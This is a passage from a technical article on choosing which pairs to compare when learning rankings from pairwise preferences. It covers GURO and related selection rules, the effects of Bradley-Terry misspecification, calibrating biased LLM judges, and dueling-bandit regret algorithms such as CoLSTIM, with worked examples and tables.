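$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda} \max_{z} \frac{z^{\top} H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^{\top}\theta^*)^2},$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the true weights, $\lambda$ gives each pair's share of the comparisons, and $H(\lambda)$ is the resulting information per comparison. The best allocation makes the worst ratio of standard error to true gap as small as possible. For score gaps of at most 3, any method that reaches the right order with error probability at most $\delta$ needs at least $0.36\,\rho^* \log(1/2.4\delta)$ labels on average. The algorithm's leading term matches this up to a constant and logarithmic factors.

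Its guarantee also includes a warm-up whose size doesn't depend on $\rho^*$. For Zhao and Jun's simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula gives more than six million warm-up labels at $\delta = 0.05$, but the practical version they ran used 75. The theory requires the learner to ask about all the selected pairs again at the end, because the confidence interval is valid only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the answers. The greedy rule skips this step, so its intervals are only a guide.

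### The rules applied to three X-rays

In the earlier example, A beat B seven times out of ten, B beat C six times out of ten, and nobody compared A with C. If each X-ray has its own feature, $H$ is the matrix $L$ from before. The table shows which pair each rule would select next.

| | A and B | B and C | A and C | Selected pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated score gap | 0.847 | 0.405 | 1.253 | |
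| Predicted chance $p$ | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.778 | |
| NormMin: $v$ | 0.690 | 0.645 | 0.945 | A and C |
| Greedy D-optimal: $p(1-p)v^2$ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.154 | A and C |
| BALD: information gain in bits | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | A and C |
| GURO: $p(1-p)v$ | 0.145 | 0.155 | 0.163 | A and C |
| Zhao-Jun: $1.96v$ minus the gap | 0.505 | 0.860 | 0.599 | B and C |

GURO scores A and B at $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.690 = 0.145$, B and C at $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.645 = 0.155$, and A and C at $0.778 \times 0.222 \times 0.945 = 0.163$. Answers about A and C would be the least noisy, but that pair's standard error is large enough to outweigh this, so GURO selects it. NormMin selects the same pair by a wider margin because it leaves out the noise.

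For the Zhao-Jun rule with 95 per cent intervals, the three pairs' intervals extend past zero by $1.96 \times 0.690 - 0.847 = 0.505$, $1.96 \times 0.645 - 0.405 = 0.860$ and $1.96 \times 0.945 - 1.253 = 0.599$. The second interval, for B and C, is the narrowest but extends furthest past zero.

GURO is designed to reduce the largest error in a predicted chance, and NormMin the largest error in a score gap. The Zhao-Jun rule is designed to settle the order that is most in doubt. Under a normal approximation, the expected ordering error in this example is about 16 per cent. Ten more comparisons of B and C would reduce it to about 13 per cent, and ten more of A and C to about 14 per cent, so the Zhao-Jun choice of B and C is slightly better here.

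That choice depends on the confidence level. If the interval extends more than 2.83 standard errors either way (about 99.5 per cent confidence), the Zhao-Jun rule also selects A and C. The interval in Zhao and Jun's theorem is wider, at about 5.4 standard errors for this example with $\delta = 0.05$. The rule behaves much like NormMin when the interval is very wide, and selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap when it is very narrow.

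### How GURO performed

Bergström and colleagues first tested GURO on the simulated task described earlier, in which each method had 2,000 comparisons to order 200 X-rays. The true order came from a linear model fitted to the patients' ages. When two X-rays differed by ten years in predicted age, the older-looking one had a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

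GURO and BayesGURO performed about equally well and had lower ordering errors than BALD, uniform random selection and CoLSTIM, a method designed to minimise regret. NormMin did worse than uniform selection, which fits its tendency to return to obvious pairs. When the methods learned from younger patients' X-rays and then ranked unseen ones from older patients, as described earlier, error rose least for GURO and BayesGURO.

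BALD improved as quickly as GURO at first, but then stopped improving. Bergström and colleagues think the most likely reason is that BALD avoids pairs with noisy answers. Another possible cause is their formula for BALD, which replaces the second part of the information gain with an approximation that is accurate only for small score gaps. For a gap of 3, the formula gives about 0.08 bits even if the model has no uncertainty left. An evenly matched pair with a standard error of 0.3 has a true gain of 0.016 bits. Late in a run, the formula could therefore favour pairs whose order is already obvious. A test with the exact information gain would show which explanation is right.

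The other tests used answers that human annotators had already given.

| Dataset | Question | Items | Features | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageClarity | Which image is more distorted? | 100 | 63 | 27,730 |
| WiscAds | Which political advertisement is more negative? | 935 | 162 | 9,528 |
| IMDB-WIKI-SbS | Who looks older? | 6,072 | 75 | 110,349 |

Bergström and colleagues took the features from pretrained networks and tested on held-out answers. They ran GURO, BALD and uniform selection with both the feature-only model and the hybrid model, which adds a correction for each item. They also ran TrueSkill, which uses no features.

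On ImageClarity, the features captured distortion well and the choice of pairs made only a modest difference. On the other two datasets, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of pairs. The hybrid model outperformed the model that used features alone, whether GURO, BALD or uniform selection chose the pairs. With features alone, BALD stalled at a higher error than GURO or uniform selection. This problem was much less noticeable with the hybrid model, possibly because its many extra parameters keep $v_{ij}$ large for longer, but signs of it returned late in the run on photographs.

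Neither version of GURO did worse than its competitors on any dataset. However, in these tests a method could select only pairs that somebody had already compared, and could use each answer only once. The WiscAds annotations cover at most 2 per cent of the 436,645 possible pairs, and the photograph annotations less than 1 per cent. As a run uses up the available answers, all the methods end up with similar data. Bergström and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a test with live annotators, where the differences between methods could be larger.

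### How the Zhao-Jun rules performed

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human choices between pairs of chatbot responses. A fixed language model, Gemma 2, supplied the features, and the learner fitted only the weights, adding labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection, selection by the widest interval, D-optimal selection and two other methods. D-optimal selection did well early on and then slowed down. Selecting the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly but nearly caught up. Their rule combines an interval width with an estimated gap, which probably explains why it did well at both stages.

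They also used the learned weights to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and had two larger reward models score the picks. On average, the greedy rule's picks scored higher than those of all five competitors at each of three labelling budgets. The advantage over D-optimal selection was one of the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Zhao and Jun tested the algorithm that works in rounds in a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. After about 10,000 labels, and again after about 20,000, it had separated more pairs' intervals from zero than any of the five competitors. This criterion favours the algorithm, which is designed to separate intervals from zero, and it does not measure how many pairs were in the right order. Selecting the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse than every other method, because its labels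 went to the hard pairs. Those pairs all differed in nearly the same direction, so the labels gave little information about the rest.

Zhao and Jun did not test GURO, and they measured accuracy on separate pairs of responses instead of the error of a full ranking, so there is no direct evidence about which rule orders a whole set better. The answer may depend on the noise. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) found that, for items without features, a rule based on the entropy of each pair gave the best rankings at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, selecting pairs that would spread the estimated scores furthest apart relative to their uncertainty worked better.

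Nobody has proved that GURO is optimal. Bergström and colleagues leave open a lower bound on the ordering error for a fixed budget and an upper bound specific to GURO. Their analysis assumes that scores are a weighted sum of the features and that the logistic formula gives the correct win probabilities. If either assumption fails, $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ may be a wrong measure of how noisy a pair is, and $v_{ij}$ can become very small while the predicted gap is still wrong.

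## What happens when preferences do not follow the model?

The Bradley-Terry model is misspecified when the true comparison probabilities do not have the form it assumes. More comparisons then make the fitted scores more precise but not necessarily more accurate. The scores, and sometimes the order, also depend on which pairs the judges compared.

A ranking can make sense under weaker assumptions than the model's. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only an order in which the higher item of every pair wins at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the higher item to do at least as well as the lower one against every third item. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model meet both conditions, but so do some that don't. In the earlier example, the better item in every pair wins 60 per cent of the time, which meets both conditions, but the model would require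 an item two places higher to win 69 per cent.

### One divisive item

Suppose ten annotators each have a firm ranking of three responses. Five rank them A, B, C, one ranks them A, C, B, and four rank them B, C, A. For each comparison, a project asks one of the ten at random. A then beats B with probability 0.6, A beats C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.9. The majority order is A, B, C, so weak transitivity holds. Strong transitivity fails because A ranks above B but beats C less often than B does.

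If the project asks about all three pairs equally often, the expected wins per round of three comparisons are $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ for A, $0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3$ for B and $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ for C. The maximum-likelihood fit matches these totals, so it puts B above A, although A beats B more often than not. If most of the comparisons are between A and B, the fit puts A above B. The table shows the fit after unlimited comparisons, with C's score set to zero.

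| Share A–B | Share A–C | Share B–C | Score of A | Score of B | Fitted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.41 | 2.20 | 14% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.03 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.26 | 0.95 | 58% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.60 | 2.20 | 60% |

The true chance is 60 per cent in every row. No three scores can reproduce all three probabilities, so the fitted scores are a compromise that gives the most weight to the pairs compared most often. If the other two pairs split the remaining comparisons equally, A moves ahead once A–B receives more than three sevenths of the total.

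Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever the true log-odds do not add up, at least two ways of distributing the comparisons lead to different scores. Their proof uses comparison graphs without loops, where the gap between two items' scores is the sum of the log-odds along the only path between them. If the log-odds do not add up, different paths give different sums.

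The fitted order can be wrong even when strong transitivity holds and the true order is indisputable. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives an example with five players, numbered from best to worst. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60 per cent of games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else, but the schedule contains only the pairs 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5. Player 3 beats player 5 in 99 per cent of games. Player 2 is linked to player 5 only through player 4, whom player 2 beats in 70 per cent of games and who beats player 5 in 51 per cent. The fit gives player 3 a score of 4.60 and player 2 a score of 0.89. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the 90 per cent intervals for these two scores were far apart, so the evidence for the wrong order seemed conclusive.

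Tang and colleagues also proved that when every pair is equally likely to be compared, the fit orders items by their average win rate, which is the true order under strong transitivity.

### Active selection can change the answer

Active selection deliberately compares some pairs more often than others. In the A, B, C example, with a separate score for each item, GURO would eventually make about half its comparisons between A and B, because the fitted odds for that pair are nearly even, and would therefore put A first. NormMin would make just over a quarter of its comparisons between them and put B first, as random selection would. The estimated uncertainty in each order would keep shrinking even though the orders disagree, so a faster fall in the standard errors is not enough to show that one selection rule is better than another.

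Which order is right depends on what the ranking is for. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, calls an item's chance of beating a random opponent its Borda score. Suppose a majority of annotators prefers A to B, but B has the higher Borda score because four in ten annotators rank A last and only one in ten ranks B last. Ranking by majority would then put A above B, and ranking by Borda score would reverse them.

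*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry learning ranks responses by Borda count when annotators differ in hidden ways. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. A model fitted to a single pair follows the majority (*Differential Voting*, 2026). The Borda-like behaviour appears only when the same scores have to fit many pairs.

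### Cycles and near-copies in real data

Weak transitivity fails when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. Every order gets at least one pair wrong. If all pairs are equally common, the fit gives the three items the same score. If nobody compares C with A, the fitted order is A, B, C. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the fitted order is B, C, A.

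Language models that act as judges produce cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Having the judge reason before its verdict made pairwise rankings more accurate but less transitive. *ELSPR* (2025) cites an earlier attempt to reduce the problem with six prompt templates, but the attempt achieved little.

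Real comparisons often depart from the Bradley-Terry model, though the departure may be small. Tang and colleagues rejected the model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous language models. On Arena, the Elo system, which updates one score per player after each game, still predicted results slightly better than a model that can represent cycles (a loss of 0.6607 against 0.6611, where lower is better). Elo's advantage was larger in tennis, where most players have few matches (0.624 against 0.637). A model that allows cycles has more parameters, and a small number of comparisons may not be enough to estimate them.

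Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, identified one specific departure in 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3 per cent. The likely reason is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so a small advantage shows more clearly. Bakshi and colleagues multiply the score gap by a factor $k_{ij}$:

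$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(k_{ij}(s_i - s_j)\big).$$

With $k$ set to 1 for unrelated models, the estimates were 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted 70 per cent into 76 per cent. The correction never changes which model in a pair is favoured, and adding it barely changed the leaderboard order. Statistical models that allow cycles again predicted new votes almost no better.

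A departure from the Bradley-Terry model can be large enough to affect the ranking and still be hard to detect. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, proved that if judges compare every pair of $n$ items $k$ times, the smallest departure a test can reliably detect is of order $1/\sqrt{nk}$. A departure of order $1/\sqrt n$ can make a Bradley-Terry ranking differ from the Borda ranking, except when the ranking is fitted by maximum likelihood on equally sampled pairs, which always gives the Borda order. With only a few comparisons per pair, these two sizes are similar.

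### Features that miss what people judge by

The hybrid model is meant for cases where the features leave out what judges look at. Bergström and colleagues distinguish this problem from a wrong formula, which better features or a more flexible function can fix.

In either case, the choice of pairs affects the fitted weights. Suppose three X-rays have opacities of 0, 1 and 2 but true severity scores of 0, 2 and 1, and the model computes each score as a weight times the opacity. With equal sampling, the fitted weight is 0.43, which orders two of the three pairs correctly. If 80 per cent of the comparisons are between the second and third X-rays, the weight becomes −0.31. The model then orders that pair correctly but gets the other two wrong, because the same weight determines the order of all three pairs.

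When annotators disagree, a fitted model can reverse even a preference they all share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates two groups of voters, 60 and 40 per cent of the population, who all prefer one particular item to another. A Bradley-Terry model with two features reversed that preference more often as the number of comparisons grew, and eventually did so every time. A plain win count would not make this mistake, since an item that every voter prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. The model's features prevented it from matching the win counts.

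Sometimes the missing information can be measured. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses votes on the French site Compar:IA, extends the Bradley-Terry formula to include differences in presentation between the two responses. This separates the effect of formatting from the language model's own score.

### Biased language-model judges

A language model can compare responses far more cheaply than people can, but its preferences may differ systematically from theirs. Developers can calibrate such a judge by adjusting its probabilities to match human choices on a reference set of pairs. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) showed that active selection can undo this calibration. Suppose a judge overstates the longer response's chance of winning by 10 percentage points on factual prompts and understates it by 10 on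 creative ones. The errors cancel in an even mixture, but if the learner takes 80 per cent of its pairs from factual prompts, the judge overstates that chance by 6 points on average.

Du and colleagues therefore estimate the bias together with the human preferences. Let $z$ be the feature difference of a pair, as before, and let $u$ be a set of features that describe where the judge tends to depart from people. The model for the two kinds of label is

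$$P_{\text{human}} = \sigma(\theta^{\top} z), \qquad P_{\text{judge}} = \sigma(\theta^{\top} z + a^{\top} u).$$

Only $\theta$ is of interest. Statisticians call $a$ a nuisance parameter, because the fit has to estimate it anyway. The Fisher information for both together has a block $H_{\theta\theta}$ for the human weights, a block $H_{aa}$ for the bias and a block $H_{\theta a}$ for their overlap. The information about human preferences that remains after allowing for the bias is

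$$H_{\text{eff}} = H_{\theta\theta} - H_{\theta a} H_{aa}^{-1} H_{\theta a}^{\top}.$$

The subtracted term measures the evidence that judge bias could explain equally well. In the extreme case where $u = z$ for every pair, the judge's answers provide no information about $\theta$, so all of it comes from the human labels.

Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design selects the pairs that minimise $\operatorname{tr}(G H_{\text{eff}}^{-1})$. The matrix $G$ gives more weight to errors in $\theta$ that would change which responses the final policy produces. The method chooses all the pairs before collecting any new answers.

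Du and colleagues tested the method on archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 language-model judges and 15 budgets, which combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They repeated the test on 15 random splits. The matched baseline used the same bias model and final fit, but selected pairs by $H_{\theta\theta}$ as if none of that information overlapped with the bias.

| Selection of judge labels | Final policy's loss (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
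|---|---|---|
| None, human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Matched baseline | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Nuisance-adjusted | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The adjusted design reduced the loss by 29.1 per cent compared with the matched baseline and by 18.9 per cent compared with D-optimal selection, the strongest competitor. This loss, which Du and colleagues call regret, is a suboptimality gap rather than a sum over rounds. They measured it against a reference fitted to other human labels because the true preferences are unknown. Accuracy on held-out human choices hardly changed, and they did not measure ordering error.

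The method also requires knowing what kind of bias to look for. Du and colleagues learned the bias features from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, and did not count these comparisons towards the budgets. In a simulation, the adjusted design did worse than the matched baseline when earlier comparisons were scarce, about equally well when there were as many of them as new judge labels, and better when there were twice as many.

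### Defences and what they cost

The hybrid model's corrections help when the features are inadequate, though they add one parameter per item. They cannot fix the A, B, C example, because every item there already has its own score.

Ranking by win counts works for any preferences, even cyclic ones. Heckel and colleagues argue that the modest reduction in comparisons from a parametric model must be weighed against the harm it can do when its assumptions fail. But estimating Borda scores directly requires random opponents, so the learner cannot concentrate on informative pairs. The order also depends on which items are in the set, so A would rank above B if C were removed.

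Another option keeps a Bradley-Terry score but stops it from depending on how often each pair is compared. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) estimates the log-odds for every pair, then finds the scores that best fit those estimates, giving each pair equal weight. In the A, B, C example, this always puts B first. The method needs a usable estimate for every pair, which is easier to get for the 190 pairs among 20 language models than for the 19,900 pairs among 200 X-rays.

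If annotators disagree systematically, the project team can record who gave each answer and fit a model for each person or group. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) notes that pooled models cannot use the fact that several answers came from the same annotator. However, separate models have fewer comparisons each. With ten annotators and 2,000 comparisons of 200 X-rays, each annotator sees each X-ray only twice on average. Someone must still decide how to combine the ten rankings.

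Reserving part of the budget for random pairs gives an independent check on the fit. If 400 of 2,000 comparisons are random and stay out of the fit, they measure its accuracy to within a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but leave a fifth fewer answers to learn from. Adding random comparisons to the actively chosen ones may not restore the equal-sampling order. In the A, B, C example, if half the budget is random and half goes to A and B, that pair still receives two thirds of all comparisons and A still comes first. Weighting each answer by one over the probability of selecting its pair would correct this, but makes estimates noisier when some pairs are rarely selected. GURO always selects its top-scoring pair, so this correction works only if some pairs are instead chosen at random.

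## Where does a regret-minimising learner spend its comparisons?

A learner that minimises regret spends most of its comparisons on the best item and its closest rivals. It compares a clearly inferior item only until the results make it nearly certain that another item is better, and the number of comparisons this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The selection rules described so far count all comparisons equally, but the regret from a comparison depends on which two items are in it.

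### Dueling bandits and regret

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner picks one option in each round and receives a numerical reward, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two items and sees only which one won.

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* gives the example of a search system installed for a new customer. The system has to find which of its several ranking functions works best on that customer's documents. In each round it mixes the results of two functions into one list, and the user's clicks show which function did better. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* cites earlier evidence that such comparisons can be inferred reliably from user behaviour. But each round spent testing a bad function gives some user worse results.

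Regret adds up this loss. Let $s_*$ be the highest score and let $i$ and $j$ be the two items shown. The loss in one round can be measured in three ways:

$$r_{\text{average}} = s_* - \frac{s_i + s_j}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{strong}} = s_* - \min(s_i, s_j), \qquad r_{\text{weak}} = s_* - \max(s_i, s_j).$$

Suppose item A has a score of 3, B has 2 and C has 0. The table gives the regret of one round for four possible pairs.

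| Pair shown | Average regret | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

These names follow the survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, but usage varies. Yue and colleagues use "strong regret" for the sum of the two gaps, which is twice the average regret. Many papers measure an item's gap as the best item's chance of beating it, minus one half. On that scale B's gap is 0.23 and C's is 0.45, so showing B and C gives an average regret of 0.34. The word has a different meaning in "regret-based" models of how people form preferences, in which a judge favours behaviour that departs less from the best possible decisions.

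Chen and Frazier (2017) explain in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* that strong regret suits the search system, because the user sees results from both functions and is best served when the best function produces all of them. They add that weak regret suits a food delivery app that recommends two restaurants, because a customer whose favourite is on the screen loses nothing if the other suggestion is poor.

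Under average or strong regret, a round adds no regret only when the learner compares the best item with itself. That comparison provides no information, so every comparison that does provide information adds regret.

### How few comparisons an inferior item needs

Yue and colleagues first search for the best item, then compare it with itself for the remaining rounds. Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, compares a candidate with each other item in turn. It drops an item once the candidate is clearly better, and replaces the candidate once another item is clearly better. With $n$ items, about $\log n$ of them are each compared on the order of $n$ times, while the rest are each compared only about $\log n$ times.

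"Clearly" here requires more than the usual 95 per cent confidence. If the search ends with the wrong item, the learner shows that item in all the remaining rounds, and its regret grows in proportion to the total number of rounds $T$. Yue and colleagues therefore keep the chance of a wrong result below $1/T$, so that the expected regret from a mistake does not grow with $T$. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching $1/T$ takes on the order of $\log T$ comparisons.

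Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, worked out the exact factor. Suppose a better item beats item $i$ with probability $p$. The divergence of $p$ from one half is

$$d(p) = p \ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln\big(2(1-p)\big),$$

which measures how quickly the answers rule out the possibility that the two items are equal. For large $T$, a good learner must compare item $i$ with this better item at least about

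$$\frac{\ln T}{d(p)}$$

times on average. If it uses several better opponents, each comparison counts in proportion to its own divergence, and the total must reach $\ln T$. A "good" learner here means one whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every problem in which one item beats all the others.

For an item that the leader beats 80 per cent of the time, the divergence is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 = 0.193$. With $T = 10{,}000$, $\ln T$ is 9.21, so the number of comparisons is $9.21/0.193$, or about 48.

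| Leader's chance of winning | Divergence | Comparisons, $T$ = 10,000 | Comparisons, $T$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0050 | 1,839 | 2,758 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | 457 | 686 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 48 | 72 |
| 95% | 0.495 | 19 | 28 |

A run 100 times as long needs only 50% more comparisons. Most comparisons go to closely matched items, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the win probability's distance from one half.

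The proof compares the real problem with an imaginary one in which item $i$ is the best, because it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with every item that is better in the real problem. After $N$ comparisons with one of those items, the answers are typically about $e^{N d(p)}$ times less likely in the imaginary problem than in the real one. If $N d(p)$ is well below $\ln T$, the imaginary problem would still produce such answers with a probability well above $1/T$. The learner would then dismiss the best item and suffer regret in almost all $T$ rounds. Multiplying that probability by a regret proportional to $T$ gives an expected regret that grows as a power of $T$, which a good learner does not allow.

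Going much beyond this minimum would only add regret. Suppose a leader beats each of 19 equally good rivals 80 per cent of the time. The minimum is then about 910 comparisons, and in the other 9,090 of 10,000 rounds the learner can compare the leader with itself. Each comparison of the leader with a rival adds an average regret of 0.15 on the probability scale, so the total regret is about 136. Choosing random pairs for all 10,000 rounds would bring it to about 2,850.

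Komiyama and colleagues also gave an algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence, that comes close to the minimum. For each item, it totals the evidence that the item is not the best. Each opponent that has won at least half of its comparisons with the item adds the number of those comparisons times the estimated divergence. The algorithm keeps comparing an item only while the item's total exceeds the lowest total by no more than $\ln t$ plus a constant, where $t$ is the current round. Because $\ln t$ keeps rising, a dropped item occasionally returns, but less and less often. For large $T$, the regret of one version matches the lower bound, including the constant factor.

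The opponent in these comparisons is usually the leader, which adds no regret of its own and tends to win by a wide margin. In Komiyama and colleagues' data on six search functions, comparing each of the other functions with the leader eliminated it with the least regret. An exception is an artificial example in which the leader beats three other items 60 per cent of the time, while those three beat one another in a cycle 90 per cent of the time. Eliminating one of the three adds about a ninth as much regret if the learner compares it with the item that beats it 90 per cent of the time instead of with the leader. In both cases, the learner only needs to establish that something is better than the item, not where the item ranks among the rest.

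The count of 48 applies to long runs and can be inaccurate for short ones. With 200 items and the same 80 per cent leader, 48 comparisons for each of the other 199 items add up to about 9,500, nearly the whole run of 10,000 rounds. Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm also starts by comparing every pair once, which would take 19,900 rounds.

Under weak regret, a learner has no reason to stop comparing, because a comparison that includes the best item adds no regret. Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, always compares the two items with the most wins minus losses, and breaks ties in favour of items it has just compared. The winner of each comparison therefore stays on to face the next challenger. Once the best item is established as the winner, it can face challengers indefinitely, and Chen and Frazier proved that the expected total weak regret stays below a constant however long the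 run. The learner keeps collecting information, but nearly all of it is about how other items compare with the leader.

### CoLSTIM, step by step

The methods above learn about each item separately. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) introduces CoLSTIM, which computes scores from features, as GURO does. The features, and therefore the best item, may change from round toround, for example because a different user has arrived. CoLSTIM measures uncertainty with the matrix $M = \sum_t z_t z_t^{\top}$, where $z_t$ is the difference between the features of the two items shown in round $t$. This is the Fisher information without the weights $p(1-p)$. The uncertainty in direction $z$ is $w(z) = \sqrt{z^{\top}M^{-1}z}$.

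1. **Warm up.** Show random pairs for a set number of rounds, to get a first estimate.
2. **Estimate.** Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood to all the answers so far. With the Bradley-Terry model this is the logistic regression described earlier.
3. **Pick the leader.** Give each item the value $\hat\theta^{\top}x_i + \epsilon_i\,w(x_i)$ and take the item with the highest. The $\epsilon_i$ are random numbers, cut off at a fixed maximum size. Sometimes each item gets its own random number and sometimes all the items share one. Separate draws become rarer as the run goes on.
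4. **Pick the challenger.** Take the item with the highest value of $\hat\theta^{\top}(x_j - x_{\text{leader}}) + c\,w(x_j - x_{\text{leader}})$. This is the item's estimated lead over the leader plus an allowance for uncertainty, whose size depends on the constant $c$.
5. **Update.** Show the two items, record the winner, add $zz^{\top}$ for this pair to $M$, and return to step 2.

The random numbers in step 3 imitate the noise in a judge's impressions, so an item with an uncertain score can sometimes become the leader. In step 4, a challenger needs either a high estimated score or enough uncertainty to make up for a low one.

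Suppose the leader A has an estimated score of 2.0, B has 1.5 and C has 0.2. The uncertainty of the gap to A is 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C, and $c = 2$. B's value is $-0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$ and C's is $-1.8 + 1.6 = -0.2$, so B is the challenger, even though the gap between A and C is twice as uncertain. A is also a candidate, with a value of 0. Once the uncertainty for B falls below 0.25, B's value becomes negative too, and the learner compares A with itself. The feature difference is then zero, so $M$ does not change.

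Bengs and colleagues proved that CoLSTIM's average regret, summed over $T$ rounds with $d$ features, is at most of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. They also showed that in the worst case weak regret grows as fast with $T$ as average regret, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and Frazier's constant bound is consistent with this because it applies to a fixed set of items and becomes very large when two of them are nearly tied.

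In simulations with 50 items and 10 features, CoLSTIM had the lowest regret of the five methods tested. Another method, MaxInP, keeps a set of items that could plausibly be the best and picks the pair from that set whose comparison is most uncertain. Its regret was only slightly lower than random selection's.

### Saturation and the 2026 results

The logistic curve is nearly flat when one item is much better than the other. If the true gap between two scores is 8 but the model estimates 6, it predicts that the better item wins 99.75 per cent of the time instead of 99.97 per cent. Noticing the error would take thousands of comparisons. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*.

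Older regret bounds, including CoLSTIM's, account for saturation by assuming that every comparison could be as uninformative as the worst one. This multiplies the bound by $\kappa$, one over the smallest slope of the curve. With scores between −5 and 5, $\kappa$ is more than 22,000. CoLSTIM's theory also sets the constant $c$ proportional to one over a minimum slope, so a learner using that value would explore far too much.

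Two papers from September 2026 showed that this is too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues point out that when both items shown are close to the best, they are also close to each other. If their scores are 0.2 and 0.3 below the best, the gap between them cannot exceed 0.5, so the slope is at least 0.235, close to its maximum of 0.25. A learner with low average regret therefore makes most of its comparisons where the answers are informative about score gaps. Guaranteeing that only one of the two items is close to the best would not be enough, because the other could be far worse.

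Their algorithm picks the item with the highest estimated score as the leader. It then looks for a challenger that has a high estimated score and whose score relative to the leader's could be higher than estimated, under some score function that fits the past answers nearly as well as the current estimate. If scores are weighted sums of features and an ellipsoid describes the uncertainty, this rule has the same form as CoLSTIM's choice of challenger, but it also works for score functions that are not weighted sums.

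Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose both items at once. Their algorithm, GINOP, shows the pair with the largest sum of the two estimated scores and the uncertainty of the gap between them. For scores that are weighted sums of features, its regret is at most of order

$$d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3,$$

ignoring logarithms. The first term matches a known lower bound, and $\kappa$ no longer multiplies it. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons can be as efficient, statistically, as learning from numerical rewards.

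That conclusion applies to very long runs. With 10 features and $\kappa = 22{,}000$, the second term is 22 million, and the first exceeds it only after more than a trillion rounds. The simulations are better evidence for runs of practical length. With 30 items, 10 features and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower average regret than CoLSTIM over 20 trials.

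## Why can a learner with low regret fail to learn the order?

A learner with low regret makes only a few comparisons with each clearly inferior item. Those comparisons show that the item is not the best, but they give little information about where it ranks among the other inferior items. Finding its rank takes many more comparisons, nearly all of which add regret.

Bergström and colleagues state in an informal proposition that an algorithm with the smallest possible regret in CoLSTIM's setting can order the items arbitrarily badly. They prove it with a short example in which one feature determines the order of all the items except the best two. Those two have the same value of that feature, so comparing them teaches the learner nothing about it.

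### An example with two features

Take 20 items with two features each, and let both true weights be 1.

| Item | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The other 18 | 0 | 0.85, 0.75, …, −0.85 | 0.85, 0.75, …, −0.85 |

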